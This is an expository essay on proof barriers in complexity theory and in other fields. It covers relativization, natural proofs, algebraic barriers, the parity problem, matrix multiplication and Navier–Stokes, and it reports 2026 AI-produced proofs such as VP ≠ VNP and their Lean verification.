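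2. By the time hierarchy theorem for guessing machines, some problem L can be solved by guessing and checking in 2^n steps but not in 2^n/n steps.
3. Translate an input x of L into a 3-SAT formula. The formula has about 2^n clauses, times some polynomial in n, so writing it out would take too long. But a small circuit can compute the i-th clause from i.
4. Guess an ACC circuit W that describes a satisfying assignment. At n = 20, the assignment has over a million bits, but W might need only a few thousand gates.
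5. Build a circuit that takes i, computes the i-th clause, looks up its three variables in W and outputs 1 if the clause is false. W describes a satisfying assignment exactly when no i makes this circuit output 1.
6. Use a satisfiability algorithm for ACC circuits to check that no such i exists. If it is slightly faster than trying every i, the whole procedure solves L in fewer than 2^n/n steps, which contradicts step 2.

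(The circuit in step 3 may not be an ACC circuit. The machine guesses an equivalent one and uses the same satisfiability algorithm to check it gate by gate.)

The algorithm in step 6 takes about 2^(n − n^δ) steps for some small δ > 0. It picks n^δ of the inputs, makes a copy of the circuit for each way of setting them to 0 or 1, and joins the copies with an OR gate. The new circuit is much larger but has fewer inputs. By earlier theorems about ACC, its output depends only on how many of a certain list of products of inputs equal 1. A program can compute this number for all assignments to the inputs together by starting with a table of the products and processing one input at a time. With 20 inputs and a million products, this takes about 10 million additions, while evaluating each product at each assignment takes about a trillion steps.

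Williams's proof avoids relativization because the satisfiability algorithm uses the circuit's internal structure. If the circuit had gates that queried an oracle, the conversion to products would fail. Access to a low-degree extension of the oracle would not repair it, so the proof also avoids algebrization. The diagonalization behind the time hierarchy theorem is the step that isn't natural. It is less clear that the natural proofs barrier ever applied to ACC, because the evidence for pseudorandom functions in ACC is much weaker than the evidence for those in TC⁰.

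Williams had also shown that the argument works for general circuits. An algorithm that decides satisfiability for polynomial-size circuits faster than exhaustive search, by any superpolynomial factor, would prove that NEXP is not in P/poly. Since no algebrizing argument can prove this, the non-algebrizing step would have to come from the algorithm. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but weaker ones would also imply lower bounds. In 2015 Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, some problem solvable in 2^(O(n)) time with an oracle for satisfiability has no linear-size circuits. If the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are correct, this lower bound follows.

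These results are still far from proving P ≠ NP. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP with the much smaller class of problems whose certificates take quasi-polynomial time to check, but that class is still larger than NP, and ACC circuits are very restricted.

### The permanent and the determinant

Algebraic circuits compute polynomials by adding and multiplying variables and constants. The central problem about them concerns the determinant and the permanent, two polynomials in the n² entries of an n-by-n matrix. The determinant has one term for each way of choosing n entries with exactly one in each row and each column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the choice. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.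 For a 13-by-13 matrix, both have more than six billion terms.

The signs make the determinant easy to compute. Subtracting one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn most of the entries into zeros before calculating the products. But subtracting rows can change the permanent. If all four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are 1, the permanent is 2, and subtracting the top row from the bottom row changes it to 0.

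If each 1 in a matrix of 0s and 1s means that a certain person can do a certain job, the permanent of the matrix counts the ways to give every person a different job they can do. Edmonds's matching algorithm quickly decides whether there is at least one way. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the ways is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

*Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) traces the classes VP and VNP to Valiant's work of the same year. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0/1 values of some extra variables. These sums can have exponentially many terms but may still simplify. For instance, summing

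(e₁x₁ + 1 − e₁)(e₂x₂ + 1 − e₂)

over the four 0/1 values of e₁ and e₂ gives (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂). If VP = VNP, every sum of this kind has a small circuit.

The determinant is in VP. Gaussian elimination uses division, but Berkowitz's algorithm manages without it. The permanent is VNP-complete over every field in which 2 ≠ 0, so over those fields VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. (If 2 = 0, plus and minus are the same, and the permanent is just the determinant.)

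Until November 2026 the lower bounds for general circuits were tiny. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, gave new circuit and formula bounds for the permanent, but they were polynomial. *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (2026), whose author produced the proofs with GPT and Claude models, improves only slightly on the trivial bound. A circuit needs about n² gates just to use every entry of the matrix, and log log n is only 4 when n is 65,536.

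### Barriers for algebraic circuits

Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk proposed an algebraic version of the natural proofs barrier in 2017, as did Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf independently. In this version, the test for hardness is a polynomial whose variables are the coefficients of the polynomial being tested. For example, ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a linear expression, over the complex numbers, exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. So if these squares are the "easy" polynomials, b² − 4ac works as a test, because it is 0 for all of them and −4 for x² + y².

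An algebraic natural proof needs a nonzero polynomial D that vanishes on the coefficients of every easy polynomial but not on those of the hard one, and that has a circuit of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. The largeness condition holds automatically, since a nonzero polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) states that many known algebraic lower bounds have this form. The exceptions include the substitution method and any technique that bounds the complexity of computing a polynomial exactly but not of approximating it.

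This barrier's weakness is its assumption. Razborov and Rudich could assume that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers believe for independent reasons. The algebraic barrier instead assumes that every small nonzero D is nonzero on at least one easy polynomial. Garlík and colleagues point out that this assumption is not standard and is easily seen to be equivalent to the barrier's conclusion.

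Later work gives some evidence for and against this barrier. In 2020 Prerona Chatterjee, Mrinal Kumar and colleagues found efficient tests that vanish on all polynomials in VP with small integer coefficients. The permanent's coefficients are all 0 or 1, so one of these tests would prove it hard if the test were nonzero on it, but nobody knew whether any of them was. In 2022 Kumar and three of the same coauthors proved that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, no efficient tests exist for VNP. That supports a barrier to proving that polynomials lie outside VNP, but not a barrier to separating VNP from VP.

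The limits on rank methods do not depend on any unproved assumption. A rank method turns a polynomial f into a matrix whose entries are linear in f's coefficients, then uses the matrix's rank to measure hardness. For ax² + bxy + cy², one such matrix has rows (2a, b) and (b, 2c). Its rank is at most 1 for a square, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so a sum of k squares has rank at most k. For x² + y² the rank is 2, so x² + y² is not a single square.

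In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas used a rank method to prove superpolynomial lower bounds for algebraic circuits of constant depth, and Forbes extended their result to finite fields in 2024. But Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved in 2018 that rank methods cannot give a lower bound above 8n on the tensor rank of an n-by-n-by-n table of numbers, though most such tables have tensor rank at least about n²/3. (The tensor rank is the least number of tables of the form uᵢvⱼwₖ that add up to the given one.) They proved a similar limit for the number of d-th powers of linear expressions needed to write a polynomial of degree d as a sum. In 2019 Garg, Visu Makam, Oliveira and Wigderson extended these limits to some methods that use higher-order tensors instead of matrices.

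Another barrier affects geometric complexity theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started around 2000. They ask how large m must be for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix to equal the determinant of an m-by-m matrix whose entries are linear expressions in the original entries. In 2004, Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved a lower bound of n²/2, which remained the best for a long time. Mulmuley and Sohoni also allow limits of such determinants, and they study the symmetries of the resulting set. If the permanent belonged to this set, every type of symmetry that occurs in the functions on the permanent's own set would also occur in the functions on the determinant's set. Finding a type that occurs only for the permanent, called an occurrence obstruction, would therefore prove a lower bound on m.

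In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no occurrence obstructions exist once m is at least n^25, so these obstructions can't be used to prove a superpolynomial bound. Their theorem eliminated the simplest version of the programme but left open the use of multiplicity obstructions, which compare how many times each type occurs.

### The proofs of 23 November 2026

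Anthropic released *VP ≠ VNP over every field* on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released *VP and VNP are different* about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. As Aaronson reports, Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size

exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)),

and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), over every field in which 2 ≠ 0. (Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent.) Anthropic covers the remaining fields with a different polynomial, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which keeps only those terms of the permanent that correspond to one closed tour of all n points. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* adds that Anthropic's bounds also hold for circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

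Both bounds outgrow every polynomial, but slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and logarithms were base 2, Anthropic's bound would be n^((log n)^(1/3)). It would pass n² at n = 256 and n³ only at n = 2^27, or about 134 million. OpenAI's would pass n² at n = 65,536 and n³ at n = 2^81. The best known algorithm takes roughly 2^n steps, so the true complexity of the permanent could still lie almost anywhere between that and the lower bounds.

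In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow outlines Anthropic's proof, which uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other with a diagonalization. Strassen's original spectrum is a collection of ways to assign a number to every tensor (a table with several indices). In each assignment, the numbers must add when we put two tensors side by side, multiply when we take their product, and never increase under linear substitutions. For example, we can flatten the table into a matrix and take its rank.

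The spectrum is useful for lower bounds because of a duality, which *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) explains for the exponent of matrix multiplication. The exponent is naturally a minimum over algorithms, but it is also a maximum over the points of the spectrum. A single point is therefore enough to prove a lower bound, whereas working from the minimum requires ruling out every algorithm.

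Aaronson describes both papers as a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step followed by diagonalization, and says the techniques look similar from the little he understands so far. РБК-Україна says the approaches and parts of the proofs differ. Both can be true, since two proofs can share a plan and differ in how they carry it out. The plan also resembles the 1998 and 2010 proofs, which use a collapse or a faster algorithm to set up a diagonal argument.

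Computers have checked the proofs much more thoroughly than people have. Anthropic's paper has about 70 pages and lists Claude as its only author, and the accompanying Lean proof has about 73,000 lines. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the Lean proof passed an outside check with three independently written verifiers, which makes an error in Lean itself unlikely. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is right, but for that they only need to read the definitions of a circuit, the permanent and the bound, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Root.cz found no public record of a full independent check by mathematicians. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, and he expects that people may need years to understand the proofs.

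### Did the proofs get past the algebraic barriers?

Verifying a proof in Lean confirms its conclusion but doesn't identify the kind of argument used. Whether the November proofs evade a barrier depends on their methods, and the expert accounts published so far are brief.

The limits on rank methods don't apply to the new theorem, because they concern tensor rank and sums of powers, and the theorem concerns general circuits. Anthropic's proof also uses rank for only one of its two cases. Even a proof that used only rank might not have conflicted with these limits. The 2018 limit for polynomials of degree d grows like n^⌊d/2⌋ in the number of variables n, and the permanent's degree grows with the size of the matrix, so the limit is far above a bound as small as exp(log^(4/3) n).

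The proofs also don't conflict with the 2016 theorem about occurrence obstructions. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Aaronson says neither paper uses geometric complexity theory. The proofs still reach that programme's immediate goal. A determinant has small circuits, so if the permanent needs large ones, it can't be the determinant of a polynomial-size matrix of linear expressions. If Anthropic's bound covers approximating circuits, as kv.by reports, the permanent also can't be a limit of such determinants, which are what Mulmuley and Sohoni study. The new proofs don't settle whether multiplicity obstructions exist. Fortnow says he doesn't know what the result means for the programme's future.

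The algebraic natural proofs barrier is harder to assess. Aaronson expects diagonalization to let the proofs evade the natural proofs barrier, but the rank case could still be natural on its own. Before the November proofs, Garlík and colleagues noted that the barrier does not exclude using a natural argument to establish a statement and then a non-natural argument to derive a strong lower bound from it. Finding that a bound fails for approximating circuits would quickly show that its proof isn't natural, but Anthropic's bound reportedly holds for them, so this test is inconclusive.

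If someone extracted from either paper an efficient test D that vanishes on all of VP, this would refute the assumption behind the algebraic barrier, and there would be no such barrier for VP. It would not contradict a theorem, because the barrier has always been conditional on that assumption. If the proofs do depend on diagonalization, the assumption may still be true and the barrier may still rule out other proofs.

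Garlík and colleagues proposed another conditional limit. They showed that the constant-depth bounds of Limaye, Srinivasan, Tavenas and Forbes can be proved in VNC², a weak theory of arithmetic that can handle basic linear algebra. If superpolynomial bounds for general algebraic circuits cannot be proved in VNC², as conjectured, then no extension of these rank arguments that stays within VNC² can prove them. Lean's logic is far stronger than VNC², so a Lean proof of such bounds is consistent with the conjecture. Translating the November argument into VNC² would refute the conjecture.

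An algebraic version of relativization is the least settled of the barriers. Aaronson thinks there is probably an explanation of how the proofs evade one, but says "I don't know how to tell it yet". One of his readers asked whether such a barrier exists. Presumably it would add gates for a family of polynomials so powerful that VP and VNP become equal, so a proof that ignored how its gates work would fail. The rank argument is the natural place to look for a step that depends on the gates, but neither Aaronson nor Fortnow identifies one.

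### What separates VP ≠ VNP from P ≠ NP

An algebraic circuit for the permanent must compute it as a polynomial. A Boolean circuit for permanents of 0/1 matrices only has to output the right number for each matrix, which is a weaker requirement because different polynomials, such as x and x², can agree at 0 and 1. The Boolean circuit can also manipulate the individual bits of every intermediate result. A lower bound for algebraic circuits therefore does not carry over to Boolean ones.

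In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives another sign of this difference. Deciding whether a depth-2 circuit of AND and OR gates (with negated inputs) ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Deciding whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial takes only randomized polynomial time, because we can choose random values for the variables and check whether the output is 0. If each value comes from a set of 10,000 numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 gives 0 with probability at most 1%. Boolean circuits probably have no comparable efficient test.

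Even the Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP would be weaker than the usual target for P versus NP, which is to prove that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Every VP circuit can be rebuilt with depth on the order of (log n)², so the analogue is only the claim that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of that depth cannot count the solutions of NP problems. The usual target requires ruling out polynomial-size circuits of any depth, even for the easier task of deciding whether a solution exists.

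The known implications run from Boolean lower bounds to algebraic ones. Bürgisser proved in 2000 that, assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, if VP = VNP over the complex numbers, then every NP problem has polynomial-size circuits. Under that hypothesis, a proof that satisfiability has no such circuits would therefore also prove VP ≠ VNP. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) shows, without the hypothesis, that if some problem in PP has no polynomial-size circuits, then VP and VNP differ in the version where circuits must build all their constants from scratch. Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP was a necessary step towards the strongest Boolean results, which is why complexity theorists had treated it as a warm-up. Proving it removes one way in which those results could have been false, but it doesn't prove them.

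Experts disagree about how much closer the result brings a proof of P ≠ NP. Fortnow says that it provides no technique for handling the full power of computation. РБК-Україна quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge as calling the progress "unprecedented", and reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks it could bring a solution to P versus NP closer but that new approaches will probably be necessary. Kanade's caution fits the known barriers, because a Boolean counterpart to the rank argument might well be a fast test that most functions pass, and the original natural proofs barrier would then apply to it.

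## How have barriers in other parts of mathematics fared?

Atle Selberg found a barrier of this kind in number theory in 1949, a quarter of a century before Baker, Gill and Solovay. He noticed that sieves, the standard tools for finding primes in a set of numbers, cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number. Researchers later proved limits on their own methods for matrix multiplication and for the equations of fluid flow. In both fields, results announced in 2026 suggest that some of the goals are impossible.

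### The parity problem

A sieve estimates how many primes a set contains using only rough counts of how many of its members are multiples of each whole number d. For instance, one can count the primes between 10 and 100 by taking all the numbers in that range, subtracting the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, adding back the numbers subtracted twice, and so on. For large ranges, the rounding errors in such a sum become too large for it to give a useful estimate, so modern sieves give upper and lower bounds instead.

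Selberg split the whole numbers into two halves by whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Up to 100, 49 numbers have an even number of prime factors and 51 have an odd number. Of the 100 multiples of 3 up to 300, 51 have an even number and 49 have an odd number, because multiplying by 3 adds one factor. The multiples of any fixed d also split almost evenly, and the imbalance becomes negligible as the range grows. A sieve therefore cannot distinguish the two halves. But all the primes are in the odd half. If a sieve could prove that the odd half contains primes, the same argument would prove that the even half does too, which is false.

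The two halves serve the same purpose as the two oracles in the relativization barrier. They agree on everything the technique may use but give different answers. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) states the parity problem more loosely, as a conjecture that sieves fail on such sets "without injecting additional ingredients". Nobody could prove that version without first defining an additional ingredient. Selberg's example proves a precise version, for methods whose only information about a set is its counts of multiples.

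Sieves can still find numbers with few prime factors, as long as they don't have to determine whether the number of factors is even or odd. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture requires two primes, as in 100 = 3 + 97, while the form in Chen's theorem also allows 100 = 23 + 77, since 77 = 7 × 11. *Averages of diagonal Elliott-Halberstam problem twisted by Möbius function* (2026) attributes the remaining gap precisely to parity. Chen also proved that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. Excluding the products would prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

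In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec overcame the parity problem for numbers of the form a² + b⁴, proving that infinitely many of them are prime, such as 41 = 5² + 2⁴ and 97 = 9² + 2⁴. Such numbers are rare (fewer than 28,000 of the first million positive integers, if a and b are positive), which usually makes it harder to find primes among them.

Their extra information was about products. Let λ(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so that λ(mn) = λ(m)λ(n). Suppose that every number in some set had an even number of prime factors. If we add up λ(m)λ(n) over all products mn in the set, with m and n in suitable ranges, every term is 1 and the sum is as large as it can be. A proof that the terms mostly cancel therefore rules out this bias. Friedlander and Iwaniec proved cancellation of this kind by using the factorization

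a² + b⁴ = (a + b²i)(a − b²i),

where i is the square root of −1. A count of multiples doesn't contain this information, so their proof doesn't contradict Selberg's example.

For twin primes, the corresponding step would be to show that λ(p + 2) cancels as p runs through the primes, and nobody has done so. *Averages of diagonal Elliott-Halberstam problem twisted by Möbius function* cites a result that it would be enough to prove both the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, about how evenly primes spread over remainders, and a version of it that includes a factor like λ. Both are unproved.

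Mathematicians have completely overcome the barrier in a related setting, where polynomials over a finite field replace whole numbers and polynomials that don't factor replace primes. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) describes Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman's proof of the twin prime conjecture for polynomials over certain finite fields. The barrier is easier to overcome for polynomials because, when a polynomial has no repeated factors, a formula in its coefficients gives the parity of its number of factors. No such formula is known for whole numbers.

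### The limit on gaps between primes

In 2013, Yitang Zhang instead required both numbers to be prime but allowed them to be further apart. He proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, which was the first fixed bound anyone had proved.

Zhang's successors use a pattern of numbers h₁ < h₂ < … < h_k, chosen so that no prime always divides one of n + h₁, …, n + h_k. The pattern (0, 2, 6) qualifies, but (0, 2, 4) does not, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. They look for weights that make the average number of primes among n + h₁, …, n + h_k greater than 1. If they succeed, some n must give at least two primes, which are at most h_k − h₁ apart. Shorter patterns give smaller gaps but make it harder to get the average above 1.

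After twelve years without progress, the record bound on gaps between primes fell several times in a few days. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, proved a bound of 240 by combining two kinds of information about the remainders primes leave when divided by other numbers. The older kind covers every divisor up to a certain size, and the newer kind covers larger divisors, but only those without large prime factors. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* then lowered the bound to 186 with a proof it credits to GPT-6 Astra.

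| Numbers in the pattern | Gap between primes | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang, 2013 |
| 105 | 600 | James Maynard, 2013 |
| 50 | 246 | Polymath, an online collaboration, 2014 |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann, 2026 |
| 40 | 186 | OpenAI, 2026 |
| 3 | 6 | Polymath, assuming a generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture |

*Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript by GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, gives the lowest bound so far. MathWorld notes that OpenAI's Lean check of the 186 bound assumed several earlier results, and that as of 7 September nobody had reported an independent verification of the whole proof.

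Parity explains why the last row of the table stops at 6. Suppose that, for every n the weights favour, exactly one of n and n + 2 had an odd number of prime factors. Each would still be odd half the time, so a sieve should notice nothing unusual, but the two would never both be prime. The average number of odd members in the pair is 1, and the method needs more than 1. With three numbers the average is 1.5, so some n must give at least two odd members, and this objection disappears. The shortest pattern of three numbers has length 6, and any smaller gap would have to come from a pair. (Unlike Selberg's original example, this argument is not fully proved. It assumes that the parities of n and n + 2 are unrelated on average, which is a case of an open conjecture of Chowla.)

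Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who worked on the 186 bound, made the same point to 韩 (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. He said that finer numerical optimization cannot lower the bound from 6 to 2 because the difficulty is structural, and that the new bound is not a major mathematical breakthrough.

The twin prime conjecture remains open, and the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how regularly the primes are distributed, doesn't settle it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, and independent mathematicians checked its steps with several programs. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of λ(n) up to x grows hardly faster than √x, so it makes Selberg's two halves even harder for a sieve to distinguish.

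### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks reduces the number of multiplications for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices from 1.07 billion to about 282 million. The exponent ω is, roughly, the smallest number for which n^ω operations are enough. Strassen's method shows ω ≤ 2.807, and ω can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries.

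From 1990 to 2024, the record exponent for matrix multiplication fell only from 2.376 to 2.371339, as Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts. All the improvements used the laser method, which starts with a tensor that takes few operations to compute and multiplies many copies of it together. It then sets variables to zero until the remainder splits into separate matrix multiplications, each of which accounts for part of the low operation count. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had found the tensors that worked best.

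In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the analysis then in use could not get below 2.3725, even with arbitrarily many copies of the tensor, and that a wide class of variants could not get below 2.3078. Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou beat the first limit in 2022 by treating the three groups of variables in the tensor differently, but the second limit held until 2026.

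Josh Alman proved a limit of about 2.168 in 2019 for a much more general method, which may use any way of converting copies of a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor into matrix multiplication. The reason is easiest to see by counting independent multiplications, meaning products of pairs of numbers that share no variables. (The counts below ignore lower-order factors.)

1. Suppose that N copies of a tensor cost R^N multiplications, and that someone converts them into a multiplication of m-by-m matrices. This gives an algorithm with exponent N·log R / log m.
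2. Strassen showed that an m-by-m matrix multiplication can itself be converted into about three-quarters of m² independent multiplications.
3. If N copies of the starting tensor yield at most Q^N independent multiplications, then m² can't exceed Q^N.
4. The exponent is therefore at least 2·log R / log Q.

If R equalled Q, this argument would set no limit above 2. For the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, R is 3 and Q is about 2.755, which gives a limit of 2.168. The other tensors in the family give higher limits.

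On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ω ≤ 2.25 over the complex numbers. In a post on Computational Complexity, William Gasarch describes the result as formalized in Lean. A separate project claims to have a Lean-checked proof that extends it to every field, but Gasarch had not checked that proof.

The new exponent is below 2.3078, so if the proof is right, OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall studied. Their theorem correctly implied that researchers needed a different method to get this far. Alman's limit is intact, and 2.25 is consistent with a better use of the same tensors. Gasarch and Aaronson don't say in their brief accounts which tensor OpenAI's algorithm starts from.

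A second OpenAI paper, dated 24 November, claims that ω is exactly 9/4. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), it proves that an arithmetic circuit over any field needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplication or division gates to multiply two n×n matrices. For n = 65,536, that is about 34 billion gates, while each matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Nobody has proved a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits. Aaronson reports no independent check of the paper.

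This lower bound would also exceed the 2018 limit on rank methods, which cannot prove a lower bound above 8M on the tensor rank of an M-by-M-by-M table. The table for multiplying n-by-n matrices has M = n², and an exponent of 9/4 means its tensor rank is at least M^1.125. That is greater than 8M once n is above 4,096. OpenAI's proof must therefore use something more than a rank method, as Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP does.

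If ω is 9/4, Alman's theorem remains true, but it doesn't explain why nobody reached an exponent of 2, because no method could have. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. Anyone who shared that confidence saw the limit of 2.168 as a defect of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u changes over time. With the viscosity set to 1 and no outside force, they take the form

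∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u).

The term Δu represents the smoothing effect of viscosity, and B(u, u) represents pressure and the way the fluid carries its own motion along. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, a property called regularity. The alternative is blow-up, in which the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time.

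Many attempts to prove regularity relied on energy. The term B moves energy around without creating any, so the total kinetic energy can only fall. This is not enough in three dimensions. Take a swirl of fluid and make a copy half as wide that moves twice as fast. The copy has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it needs only half the energy. It also completes its motion in a quarter of the time. A flow could in principle keep passing its energy to ever smaller copies and lose half of it each time. If the first stage takes one second, the whole sequence ends after

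1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

by which time the speed has grown without limit. A proof of regularity has to show that B prevents this.

In 2014 Terence Tao constructed an equation for which he could prove that a smooth starting flow blows up. He replaced B with an average of B over rotations, changes of scale and certain adjustments to the frequencies of the flow. The averaged term also conserves energy and obeys the usual estimates of how large B(u, u) can be. Tao designed the averaged term to hold energy at one scale until nearly all of it could pass quickly to the next smaller one. A regularity proof that used only energy conservation and those estimates would also apply to Tao's equation, where its conclusion is false. Any successful proof would therefore have to use some finer feature of B that averaging destroys.

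On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution in the other direction, a proof that the equations can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce the 166-page proof. The proof's Lean code compiles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says mathematicians seem to agree that it is correct. They have learned little from it so far, because the paper does not distinguish its main ideas from routine steps.

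Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on 20 November, which Understanding AI calls a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that in this paper the fluid starts calm and reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. The Clay problem also accepts breakdown under a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's theorem probably includes such a force. If it does, the September proof solves the prize problem but leaves open the unforced equation, the one Tao imitated. The November claim would settle the unforced case too, but it depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper.

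A barrier theorem can hold whether the statement people are trying to prove is false or is true but hard to prove. If the unforced equation does break down, regularity is false, and any method that used the finer features of B would fail to prove it, as energy methods have. Tao's theorem would still correctly imply that energy methods fail, but anyone who took it as advice to look for a subtler proof of regularity would have been looking for something that doesn't exist.

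Tao had allowed for this. His averaged equation was an obstacle to proving that solutions always stay smooth, but his paper also treated it as a possible design for making the true equation blow up. In the programme he proposed, the fluid itself would act as a kind of machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself.

Computers have counted more than 800 trillion pairs of twin primes below 10^18, close to the number that Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 formula predicts. The twin prime conjecture is therefore very probably true, and the parity problem is an obstacle to proving it.

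## Do the barriers explain why P versus NP stalled?

A barrier theorem shows that certain techniques cannot settle a question. It does not show that people failed to settle the question because they used those techniques. For P versus NP, that further claim has three premises:

- Past attempts used techniques from the blocked families.
- Those techniques cannot succeed.
- People rarely worked outside the blocked families, or they got further when they did.

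The last premise matters because, if many people had tried other techniques and done no better, the stall would probably have a different cause. The theorems show that the blocked techniques cannot succeed, although the natural proofs result depends on a cryptographic assumption. The historical evidence about what people tried and how far they got is weaker.

### What people tried

Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* describes how the field's approach changed from decade to decade. In the 1970s, researchers saw P versus NP as a problem of logic and tried to separate the two classes with ideas from computability theory. In the 1980s, most came to see it as a problem about circuits, to be solved by analyzing more and more powerful kinds of circuit. The computability arguments relativize and nearly all the circuit bounds are natural, so the claim that researchers worked within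 the families of techniques that the barriers block holds up well for those two decades.

It is harder to check for the many people who have announced a solution. Ken (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, counted the 116 claims on a list that Gerhard Woeginger kept until 2016. Of these, 62 were for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. The natural proofs barrier has no bearing on the 62, because it covers only lower bounds. (The list is a poor sample of serious work, since anyone can claim a proof.)

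Aaronson says there have been hundreds of flawed proofs of P ≠ NP, and that critics could reject every one he knows of without using any of the three barriers, because each argument would also have shown that some problem in P is hard. Vinay Deolalikar's 2010 attempt, which received the most attention, relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3-SAT formulas. Critics pointed out that random instances of XorSat, in which each clause is an equation modulo 2, have the same properties, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Deolalikar's argument would have put XorSat outside P, so it had to contain a mistake, which people found later.

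This objection works like a small barrier theorem, though it is not one of the three famous ones. No argument that uses only properties that 3-SAT and XorSat share can separate them.

Historians would also have trouble sorting old papers by whether a barrier applies to them. Garlík and colleagues note that barriers can have an "ad-hoc flavour", since it isn't always clear whether an argument falls under one. They find it unclear what relativization implies for low-depth circuits, and it can be hard to identify the natural property in a given proof.

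### Did progress slow before 1994?

Baker, Gill and Solovay published the relativization barrier four years after Cook stated the problem. Failed attempts at plain diagonalization can therefore explain most of the years without progress only if people kept trying it after they knew it would fail.

The circuit work that followed went well at first. William Gasarch has polled theorists about P versus NP three times, and some of their answers recall the optimism of the mid-1980s. In the 2012 poll, reported in Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, Paul Beame remembered a March 1986 magazine article that quoted Michael Sipser and Ron Graham as expecting a solution by 2000. Graham said that a proof within three years would not surprise him. In *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch 2002), Jeff Hirst said that in those years he had expected a solution by 1990 "for sure". Sipser has since told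 Quanta Magazine that there is "no road map".

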